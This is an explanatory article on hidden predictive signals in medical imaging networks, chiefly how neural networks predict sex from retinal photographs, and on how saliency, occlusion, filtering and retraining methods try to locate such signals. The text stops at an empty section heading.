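# Hidden predictive signals in medical imaging models that clinicians cannot see

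## What is a hidden signal in a medical image?

A hidden signal in a medical image is information that a trained neural network can use to predict some fact about the patient, but that clinicians do not recognize by eye. A neural network here is a large mathematical function that turns an image's pixel values into a prediction. Researchers have found such signals in brain scans and in three cheaper, more routine kinds of recording. The first is the fundus photograph, a color picture of the back of the eye. It shows the retina with its blood vessels, the optic disc (the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the dark spot near the middle, which serves sharp central vision). The second is the electrocardiogram, or ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity picked up by electrodes on the skin. The third is the chest X-ray, a shadow picture of the heart, lungs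 and ribs in which dense tissue such as bone appears white.

Doctors read medical images for signs of disease. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a retinal image and self-reported race from an X-ray, which doctors are not trained to do.

### The retina study of 2018

Much of the interest in these signals goes back to a Google team's paper, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018). The team trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Of these, 48,101 came from UK Biobank, a British health study of volunteers aged 40 to 69, and were mostly white and mostly without diabetes. The other 236,234 came from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. More than half of the EyePACS patients were Hispanic,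 most had diabetes, and their clinics used a variety of cameras.

The team trained the networks to predict age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure, body mass index (BMI) and HbA1c, a test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Both datasets included age and sex, but only EyePACS included HbA1c, and only UK Biobank included the other labels.

The network starts with random values for its 22 million parameters, so its first predictions are meaningless. For each photograph, the training procedure compares the prediction with the true label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection until most predictions are right. Nobody specifies what to measure, and the label is the only guidance, so a network can pick up a signal that no doctor has described or one that nobody wanted. A network with 22 million parameters can also memorize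 its examples, so Poplin and colleagues kept back a small set of images and stopped training when performance on that set no longer improved. They then averaged the output of ten such networks and tested it on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS, none of whom were in the training data.

For yes-or-no labels they reported the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. For smoking, for example, the AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen smoker's photograph than to a randomly chosen non-smoker's. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect (Wu and Liu, 2022, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*).

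An AUC is easy to mistake for accuracy. In the blog post announcing the results, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Peng (2018) wrote that the algorithm could tell a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's 71% of the time. That figure is an AUC, so it applies to pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker. Only about 10% of the UK Biobank test patients smoked, so a program that answered "non-smoker" for everybody would be right about 90% of the time and still have an AUC of 0.5.

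| Label | Network's result | Result without the image | Maps highlighting vessels | Maps highlighting optic disc | Maps highlighting nonspecific areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Age | off by 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Current smoking | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Systolic pressure | off by 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 98% | 14% | 54% |
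| Diastolic pressure | off by 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| BMI | off by 3.29 | 3.62 | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The table shows results for the UK Biobank test patients. For numeric labels, the "without the image" column gives the average error from guessing the group average for every patient. The network predicted age and sex well, and did so again for the EyePACS patients, with an average age error of 3.42 years and the same AUC of 0.97 for sex. Its average error for systolic pressure (11.35 mmHg in the full results, 11.23 in the abstract) was about 3 mmHg lower than guessing. However, its predictions stopped rising at around 150 mmHg, so it did worst on the patients whose blood pressure should worry a doctor most. Its BMI predictions were barely better than guessing. The team also tried to predict heart attacks and strokes directly, a harder claim that needs separate discussion.

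Ilanchezian et al. (2021) infer from ophthalmologists' performance that differences between male and female fundus images are not obvious. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested whether 26 ophthalmologists could tell the two apart. The ophthalmologists started at chance level and did no better than 31 people without medical expertise.

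The 0.97 may overstate how well the model would do on data from elsewhere. Poplin and colleagues call their two test sets independent, and no patient appears in both the training and test data, but the test patients came from the same two organizations as the training patients. External validation is stricter because it uses data from a source that had no part in training, such as another hospital, other cameras or another population. Scores often drop under this test. Wu and Liu found that most studies predicting sex from the retina skipped it and typically reported AUCs above 0.95. They single out a network by Rim and colleagues as the exception. It scored 0.96 on patients from its own source and between 0.80 and 0.91 on four outside collections. Those lower scores are still far above chance, so the signal is real in some sense, but part of the original score was evidently specific to the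 original data.

The last three columns of the table come from attention maps, a kind of saliency map (a heat map of the image regions that most affect a network's output). Poplin and colleagues produced 100 maps for each label and showed them in shuffled order to three ophthalmologists, who marked which anatomy was highlighted without knowing what each map was meant to explain. One map can highlight several structures, so the percentages add up to more than 100. For sex, the ophthalmologists marked the optic disc most often, followed closely by the vessels. Retellings tend to omit that the team made the maps with a separate, smaller and less accurate network. The maps show where that network found its information, and the network that scored 0.97 may have used more.

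### How small differences add up

A trained eye can miss what a network gets right in 97 pairs out of 100, and simple arithmetic offers one explanation. The usual measure of a difference between two groups is the effect size d, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (roughly, how far individuals typically are from their own group's average). For comparison, *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022) gives d = 1.63 for the difference in adult height between men and women, which everybody notices.

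Suppose some measure of the retinal vessels differs between men and women with an effect size of d = 0.4. The two distributions overlap by 84%, and a guess at a person's sex based on that measure alone is right 58% of the time. An ophthalmologist could look at retinas for a whole career without noticing the difference.

Several such features together put a larger distance, D, between the groups. If the features are independent of one another, the squares add:

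D² = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²

Two formulas then turn D into a score:

accuracy = Φ(D/2)

AUC = Φ(D/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. The best cut-off between the groups is halfway between their averages, D/2 from each, and Φ(D/2) is the share of people who fall on the correct side of it. The AUC is based on comparing two random people, one from each group, rather than one person with a fixed cut-off. Its formula divides D by √2 because the difference between two people's scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score.

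If 25 independent features each have d = 0.4, then D² = 25 × 0.16 = 4, so D = 2. Accuracy is then Φ(1), or 84%, and the AUC is Φ(1.41), about 0.92. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a D of about 2.66, which would take about 44 such features. A very high AUC therefore does not require any single conspicuous difference, though nobody has shown that the retina has many small, independent differences like these.

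The formulas assume bell-shaped distributions with equal spread in both groups, and the one for accuracy also assumes equal numbers of men and women. They also assume that the features are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Eyes with longer vessels probably have more branches too, and a feature that largely repeats another adds little. Two features of d = 0.4 give D² = 0.32 if they are independent, but only 0.21 if their correlation is 0.5. A negative correlation increases D², to 0.64 if the correlation is −0.5. Del Giudice argues that one cannot judge the total by looking at each feature separately.

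A model's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether it relies on one strong signal or many weak ones. Replication Index's *Making Mountains Out of Molehills* (2025), a blog post about sex differences in psychology, accepts that a composite of many modest differences can sort men from women with over 90% accuracy, but denies that this is evidence of one giant biological cause. Similarly, a network that makes accurate predictions from retinal images may be combining many small differences rather than detecting a single feature.

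### Where a signal can come from

The most exciting possibility is that the signal reflects biology nobody has yet described, such as a real difference in the patient's vessels or optic disc.

The signal may instead be a known covariate, meaning a fact about the patient that is related to the outcome and that anyone could record without the image. For example, blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that can estimate age to within about three years can make a fair guess at systolic pressure without detecting any effect of pressure. The attention maps can't rule this out, because they highlight vessels in 95% of cases for age and 98% for systolic pressure. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) cites work on how far sex and age influence the other predictions. Disease can also be a covariate. If an eye disease is more common in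 men, a network could use its scars to predict sex, so Delavari and colleagues removed every diseased eye from their data before training.

The signal may also lie in the acquisition parameters, meaning how the picture was taken and processed. If one EyePACS clinic had an unusual camera and mostly elderly patients, the camera's color cast would predict age. The clinic would be a confounder, a third factor that makes image and label vary together though neither explains the other. EyePACS clinics did use many cameras, and they dilated the pupil for only about 40% of the images, so this kind of confounding was possible. The maps for BMI and diastolic pressure were also often uniform or highlighted the circular border of the photograph. Poplin and colleagues took this to suggest a signal spread diffusely through the image, but the border contains no anatomy, and a trace of how someone took the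 picture could produce similar maps, as could a small network that had learned very little.

Acquisition also matters in a less worrying way, because it determines how much of the anatomy the image shows. Betzler, Yang and colleagues compared networks that predicted sex from photographs centered on the optic disc, the macula or the outer retina, on the premise that each field captures sex-related features to a different extent.

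Checking whether a heat map highlights plausible anatomy helps detect a model's reliance on artifacts, and the review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends heat maps for that purpose. The check doesn't help with covariates such as age, because signs of age appear in plausible anatomy.

### From a prediction to an explanation

Getting from a high AUC to medical knowledge takes several steps, and it is easy to assume that a study includes more of them than it does.

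1. Predicting the label: a network does better than chance on patients it has not met.
2. Locating the signal: researchers find out which part of the image, or which kind of detail, the prediction depends on.
3. Naming a measurable feature: someone can state what differs, for instance the total length of the vessels, and measure it without the network.
4. Confirming it on new data: the difference shows up again in patients who played no part in finding it.
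5. Explaining its cause: there is evidence for why the feature goes with the label.

For sex, Poplin and colleagues took the first step convincingly and the second roughly. They pointed to the optic disc but did not establish whether it differs in size, color, shape or something else.

Delavari and colleagues designed their study to get from the second step to the fourth. They used visualizations of a trained network only as inspiration for 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas might differ. They tested all 14 on fresh images, and nine passed. They then retested those nine on another fresh set, and five passed. This attrition is why confirmation should be a separate step, since someone who tests forty useless features at the customary 5% threshold will find two "significant" ones on average.

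People usually give a trained model images and act on its predictions. They can instead study what the model has learned and then, if all goes well, put it aside, an approach some AI researchers call "microscope AI". *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* describes how biomarkers (measurable features with a tested relation to a biological state or outcome) traditionally start from a human hunch, but experts cannot have hunches about patterns they fail to grasp. Peng thought the retina work might amount to a new method of discovery, in which the hypotheses come from the network. However, a network trained on labels can only find patterns that correlate with the labels people chose.

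One objection is that explanations can mislead. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments on both sides. Critics cite radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that this was false. They also cite drugs for irregular heartbeat that were expected to protect patients after a heart attack but instead increased deaths from irregular heartbeat. Blackman and Veerapen reply that science normally involves pursuing leads that turn out to be wrong. That seems right for research, provided nobody treats a patient based only on a heat map and a plausible explanation.

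Sex is an easy, low-stakes label to practice on. Almost every medical dataset records it, men and women appear in similar numbers, and doctors don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex.

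## How do researchers look for where the signal sits?

A network that classifies retinal photographs as male or female with an AUC of 0.97 outputs only a score. To find out which part of the photograph the score depends on, researchers either calculate it from the network's internal workings or alter the photograph and measure how the predictions change. All of these methods can mislead, and some of the most popular ones did badly when researchers tested them.

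### Heat maps from gradients

The simplest heat map is gradient saliency. A researcher feeds one image through the trained network and computes, for every pixel, how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the network's score for the label, and E is a map with one value per pixel. Software usually drops each value's sign and draws large values as bright spots.

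The map only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a large scar has pushed a network's output to 0.9999. Brightening one pixel of the scar barely changes the output, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the scar determined the answer. This problem is called saturation.

Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, and several variants are meant to fix one problem or the other. Integrated Gradients fades the image in from a blank one and adds up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided Backprop discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures.

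Grad-CAM, probably the most familiar heat map in medical papers, works at a coarser level. Networks for images usually consist of layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, A₁ to Aₙ, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight and adds the grids up:

wₖ = the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all cells of grid k

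M = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

A pattern gets a large weight if more of it would raise the score. The max sets negative cells to zero, so the map M shows only evidence for the label. Software then stretches M to the size of the image. For chest X-rays, The Decoder, an AI news site, gives typical sizes of 14 by 14 cells for the map and about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels for the image. Each cell then covers a square about 143 pixels wide, so the smooth blob on the screen looks far more precise than the underlying map.

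### Covering part of the image

Occlusion doesn't require access to the network's internals. A researcher covers one part of the image with a gray square, records how far the score falls, and repeats this at every position. The drops in score make up the map. Region masking works the same way but covers whole anatomical structures, such as the optic disc or all the vessels, instead of squares on a grid. Researchers have used such masks on networks that detect anemia from retinal photographs.

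Both methods can miss a signal that is present in two places. Consider a made-up network that predicts sex from the optic disc and one large vessel. Each region gives a value of 1 for men and 0 for women, and a covered region gives 0. The network's score is the larger of the two values. The table compares its score for a man's photograph with those of two other networks, one that learned to use only the disc and one trained from scratch on photographs with the same regions covered.

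| Covered region | Network using the larger value | Network using only the disc | Network trained on covered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | max(1, 1) = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disc | max(0, 1) = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vessel | max(1, 0) = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | max(0, 0) = 0 | 0 | a guess |

The first network uses only the disc and the vessel, and either one is enough, so covering just one doesn't change its output. Its occlusion map is therefore blank, and anyone reading it would wrongly conclude that neither region matters. Only covering both at once reveals that the network relies on them. With ten redundant regions, there would be 1,023 combinations to try.

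A partial remedy is to also run the test in reverse, covering everything except the region of interest. If the network still predicts well with only the disc visible, the disc alone contains enough information for the prediction, whatever the occlusion map showed.

A signal made of many small differences is nearly as hard to find, even when none of them are redundant. The 25 independent features of d = 0.4 from the earlier calculation together give an AUC of 0.921. Removing any one of them leaves D² = 24 × 0.16 = 3.84 and lowers the AUC to 0.917, a drop too small to distinguish from noise in most test sets.

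Covering part of an image can also make an unimportant region seem important. A retinal image with a gray square on it is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the square hid useful information.

### What the network uses and what the image contains

A network's accuracy can fall sharply on altered images because it wasn't trained on images like them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and these networks got 63.53% right. Most of the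 information was still in the damaged photographs, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form.

Masking a region at test time shows how much one network depends on it, although the result also includes any harm the mask itself does. Retraining on masked images shows whether the rest of the image still contains enough information to predict the label. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanation methods, also distinguishes testing one model from testing what is informative in the dataset.

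The table above shows this difference. Covering the disc ruins the disc-only network's performance, so that network depends on the disc. A new network trained without the disc scores perfectly using the vessel, so the disc is not the only source of the information. Both findings are correct, but a paper that used the second to describe the first network would wrongly conclude that that network does not depend on the disc.

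Retraining can also mislead. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a researcher blanks out every optic disc along its exact outline, the new network can still detect the disc's size and shape from the hole. Covering the same large circle in every photograph reveals less about the disc.

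### Small patches, blur and frequencies

Some researchers design networks that can use only a small part of an image at a time. A BagNet, for example, scores small windows of an image separately, each perhaps 33 pixels wide, and averages the scores to make its prediction. Researchers can therefore map the window scores directly instead of estimating a heat map afterwards. *MedicalPatchNet*, a patch-based classifier from 2026, applies this general approach to chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on 223,414 X-rays from 64,540 patients and compared its maps with Grad-CAM maps of a standard network.

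If a BagNet predicts a label about as well as an ordinary network, local detail is enough to predict it. A BagNet can't measure anything larger than its window, such as the distance from the optic disc to the macula. Its maps also show only where the BagNet found a signal, and an ordinary network may use a different one.

Blurring or shrinking an image removes fine detail throughout it. If a network trained on photographs only 32 pixels wide still predicted sex well, the thinnest vessels could not be essential, because images that small don't show them. But overall color and brightness remain however small the image gets, and they depend on the camera as well as the eye.

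Filtering through the Fourier transform does the same job with more control. The transform, F, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, like stripes of different widths and directions. The researcher deletes some of the waves and converts the rest back into an image:

filtered image = F⁻¹(H × F(image))

H is 1 for every wave the researcher keeps and 0 for every wave they delete. A low-pass filter keeps the waves up to some cut-off and leaves a blurry image of coarse shapes. A high-pass filter keeps the waves above the cut-off and leaves edges and fine texture on a flat background. The cut-off is measured in stripes across the picture, so a low-pass cut-off of 10 in a photograph 500 pixels wide removes every wave narrower than 50 pixels. A researcher can find which scale of detail the prediction depends on by moving the cut-off and recording the AUC each time. Studies of self-reported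 race in X-rays relied heavily on this method.

Frequency filtering shows the scale of the signal but not its location, because each wave runs across the whole image. It also doesn't identify the structure that carries the signal, because a vessel, for example, has a coarse path and sharp edges and so appears in both the low-pass and high-pass images. Fine texture also includes sensor noise and traces of image compression, so a model may score well on high-pass images for reasons unrelated to tissue. Filtered images are as unfamiliar to the original network as masked ones, so it matters just as much here whether researchers test that network or retrain it on the altered images.

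### Looking at the network's own features

Feature visualization creates a synthetic picture of what one part of a network responds to most. Software begins with random noise, not a patient's image, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activity of one internal unit, or the score for one label, as far as possible. Without constraints, the result tends to look like static, so researchers add rules that favor smooth, natural-looking images. The final picture then depends partly on those rules, and it may exaggerate a pattern far beyond anything that occurs in a real eye.

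Concept methods begin with a feature that a person can already name, such as twisted vessels. A researcher collects images with and without the feature, finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, and checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for the label. This is a fair way to test a feature that researchers already suspect, but it can't suggest new ones.

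Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in research on language models, don't need such a list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal values as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one recognizable thing. Somebody still has to look at the images that activate an entry and decide what they have in common, which clinicians have trouble doing with a hidden signal.

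### Tests of the heat maps

People long judged heat maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them more strictly by replacing the learned parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. This gradually destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a lot. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps did change. The maps from Guided Backprop, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative signs of the map's values became unrelated to those in the original almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible.

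In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorized the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop maps from these networks still highlighted much of the handwritten digit. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. In a retinal photograph, the most obvious edges are the vessels and the rim of the optic disc, so a method with this fault could highlight convincing anatomy for any label.

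The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the random-parameter test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Hooker and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a map can pass this test and still be inaccurate. They tested 18 kinds of map on three image collections. For each kind, they ranked the pixels of every image by importance, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color, and trained five new networks on each altered dataset. If the top-ranked pixels are the important ones, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels. Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random removal, on every collection and at every level. Without retraining, the same maps had appeared to work. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better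 than random.

Even that success is open to doubt. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network, so it can't make a map more faithful, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is that neighboring pixels contain similar information. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% after a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. A map therefore scores better if the pixels it marks for removal form solid blocks. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects.

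With medical images, researchers can also check whether a heat map falls inside a radiologist's outline of the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heat-map methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one labeled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. The scores below combine how much of the outlined area a map finds with how much it highlights by mistake. A perfect score is 1.

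| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row comes from a single fixed map, the average of the outlines in the training and validation images, which takes no account of the individual patient. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, was significantly better than this map. XRAI also failed the random-parameter test, because its maps stayed too similar after Arun and colleagues randomized the whole network. Some of its apparent performance may therefore come from the image itself rather than what the network learned.

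Guided Backprop failed that test in Adebayo and colleagues' study but passed it in Arun and colleagues' study. The two groups used different images, and Arun and colleagues set their own pass mark, which required a map to change at least as much as it would between two random patients. Whether a method passes evidently depends on such details.

They also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the maps. On the pneumothorax images, similarity averaged 0.643 for the most consistent method and 0.176 for the least consistent, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two networks may legitimately rely on different cues, but a research group that publishes a map from a single network can't know how much of it would reappear after a second training run.

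Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) added a comparison with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how well people agree. Of seven methods, including occlusion, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the first group's outlines, but its overlap with them was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. The gap was largest for findings that were small, irregular or in several places, and reached 76.2% for lung lesions. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the second group's.

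Accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate heat maps. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues concede that they can't easily tell whether the heat map method or the network causes these misses. A network might use something next to the device to make its prediction, and a heat map that highlighted that spot would be correct.

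For hidden signals this ambiguity is worse, because there is no outline to compare with. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network directly on outlines when location is the goal, but nobody can outline the features that mark a retina as male. Developers also ask clinicians whether heat maps look plausible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a lung disease classifier from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from correct predictions and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. That is mildly reassuring for pneumonia, where clinicians know what to expect. But plausibility ratings can't replace outlines for a hidden signal, because clinicians don't know what the map should show, and one that surprises them might be the most useful.

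### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to make medical AI trustworthy, transparent and less biased for decisions about individual patients. A bright patch over the lower lung on a heat map doesn't show whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or the exposure of the film, and a doctor who already suspects fluid will probably assume it was fluid. The explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right.

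The evidence above mostly supports them, but they are concerned with individual decisions. In research on hidden signals, the same tools only have to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test separately on new images, as Delavari and colleagues did, so a misleading map wastes effort but does little other harm. Blackman and Veerapen add that researchers can study how a black box's outputs vary with its inputs, which is what occlusion and filtering do.

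A map can also expose a bad signal, and it doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to raise suspicion. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a brain scan classifier that correctly detected a tumor, but an explanation tool showed that the classifier was relying on the patient's eyeball.

Separate testing can rule out features that a map highlighted for no good reason, but it can't recover features that never appeared on the map, like the disc and the vessel in the worked example. Nobody thinks to test a region that looks blank. Failing to locate a signal is therefore much weaker evidence than locating one, and researchers who report such a failure should at least have covered regions in combination and retrained the model on what was left.

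## How do networks tell male from female retinas?

Nobody can yet fully explain how networks tell male from female retinas. Men's and women's retinas differ slightly in how the blood vessels run and branch and in the color around the optic disc. Networks lose much of their accuracy when the photograph lacks the vessels or the disc. But the differences researchers have measured so far are much too small to produce an AUC of 0.97.

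### Features that doctors could already measure

In one of the first attempts, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita and colleagues (2020) used no neural network. They analyzed photographs of one eye from each of 112 healthy volunteers, 76 men and 36 women with an average age of 25.8. They measured features eye specialists had already defined, such as the average red, green and blue levels around the optic disc, how oval the disc is, the path of the main arteries and the angles between vessels. They also measured tessellation, a streaky pattern where deeper vessels show through the retina.

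They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of being male. To test it, they fitted the formula to 111 eyes, predicted the sex for the remaining one, and repeated this for every eye. The best formula scored 77.9% and used green and blue brightness beside the disc, tessellation in two places, the shape of the disc, and the path and angle of the arteries.

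The abstract calls the 77.9% an accuracy rate, but no number of correct answers out of 112 eyes gives that figure (87 would be 77.7% and 88 would be 78.6%). It is probably an AUC, which is what the same team calls it in a later paper on schoolchildren, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. Always answering "man" would have been right for 68% of these volunteers, so an accuracy of 78% would be only a modest improvement, whereas an AUC of 0.78 is clearly better than chance.

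In the later paper, women's retinas were brighter in green and blue than men's, and their optic discs were more oval. Their artery that curves above the macula also ran closer to the fovea, the small pit at the macula's center.

Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's team tested about 40 features on the same eyes without correcting for the number of tests, so a couple of them could have seemed to differ between the sexes by chance. They add that the features came from clinical knowledge. Even a real difference might therefore be unrelated to what a network uses.

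### From occlusion maps to vessel angles

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) started from a network instead. Their letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, takes its title from the paper it answers. By 2020, ophthalmologists had suggested many explanations for the Google team's result, including the thickness of the optic nerve head and, less seriously, traces of mascara.

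Dieck and colleagues trained their network on 70% of UK Biobank's retinal photographs and tested it on another 10%, where it was right 82.9% of the time. They describe this as reproducing the Google result, but their network was noticeably weaker, since Google's AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% under the formulas given earlier. Their network also had less training data, because the Google team used EyePACS photographs as well.

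Dieck and colleagues took one of their hypotheses from genetics. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and early in development each cell switches one of them off at random. A woman's retina is therefore a patchwork of cells that use different X chromosomes, and a network might detect the patchwork. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and no patchwork, so a network that depended on it should not recognize their retinas as female. The researchers collected 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, and the network classified 33 of them as female. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to make the patchwork a very unlikely explanation for this network's performance.

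The team then made occlusion maps for 120 photographs. About 80% of the maps had a strong signal around the optic disc, and about half also had one at the center of the macula. To find out whether the size, shape or position of these structures was responsible, the researchers drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs. The measurements overlapped so much between men and women that they were of little use for telling the sexes apart.

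The researchers looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, concentrating on the area around the optic disc. They noticed the vessels leaving the disc, and measurements confirmed that the angles between these vessels were related to sex. The angles were also strongly correlated with one another. To teach people, the researchers chose the angle between the upper and lower veins on the nose side of the disc, which was the easiest to see and tended to be narrower in women.

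This broadly agrees with the result from Yamashita and colleagues, who already knew of work suggesting that women's eyeballs are shaped more like a rugby ball, which would bring the upper and lower vessels closer together. Dieck and colleagues say they noticed the vessels through the occlusion maps, without that knowledge, though people still had to study the photographs and decide what to measure.

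They also published an online quiz to test how useful the angle was. Players read a tutorial, practiced on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54% correct, and a majority vote over their answers reached 58%. The best players reached about 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The average was significantly better than chance, but it was low enough that the rule clearly leaves out most of what the network had learned.

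### Removing vessels, discs and foveas

The most informative removal experiment comes from a hospital in South Korea. In *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 216,866 retinal photographs of people without hypertension, diabetes or a history of smoking. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. They then used software to find the vessels in every photograph and paint over them with colors from the surrounding tissue. A new network trained on the edited photographs reached an AUC of only 0.682. Erasing the fovea instead gave 0.881, although the methods section describes training a new network only for the photographs with the vessels erased.

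Kim and colleagues retrained the network on the vessel-free photographs, so the low score can't come merely from showing it unfamiliar pictures. Painting over the vessels didn't ruin the photographs in general either, since a network trained to predict age from them was off by 3.19 years on average, compared with 3.06 years for the originals. Sex prediction therefore seems to need the vessels far more than age prediction does. But the largest vessels cross the optic disc, so painting over them also changes the disc, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

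Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues found that a BagNet, which uses only small patches of an image, did about as well as a standard network (*Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*). Patches around the optic disc provided most of the evidence for "male" and those around the macula most of the evidence for "female", but the researchers could not identify which features in those patches distinguished the sexes.

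The BagNet result limits the possible explanations. A BagNet can't compare two vessels that never appear in the same patch, so it can't measure a wide angle between them. It could still respond to the slope of a single vessel. It could also in effect count features such as branch points, if each patch containing one added a little evidence for "male".

*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared different views of the retina using 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore. For people under 65, the AUC was 0.91 for photographs centered on the disc, 0.89 for those centered on the macula and 0.85 for views of the outer retina. For older people, the AUCs were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.76. Combining all of a person's photographs raised the overall AUC from 0.87 to 0.94.

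Some of the outer views still included the disc. On the 649 that did not, the AUC was 0.69, and Betzler and colleagues concluded that networks rely mainly on the disc. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because views without the disc also lack the thickest vessels, which spread out from it. They also did not train a network specifically on views without the disc, so 0.69 may underestimate the information about sex in those views.

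Korot and colleagues had found signs that the fovea matters. They trained a network on UK Biobank photographs using a commercial service that requires no programming, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Almost all of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, where accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% in the other Moorfields eyes.

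The disease may have destroyed the signal at the fovea. But the network was trained mostly on healthy volunteers, so a diseased fovea could also disrupt the prediction because it differs from most of the training images, as a gray square does. The network also correctly classified 77.0% of UK Biobank's rejected photographs, which retina specialists considered too poor to assess, so at least part of the signal must survive in photographs where fine detail is hard to see.

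### Looking below the surface

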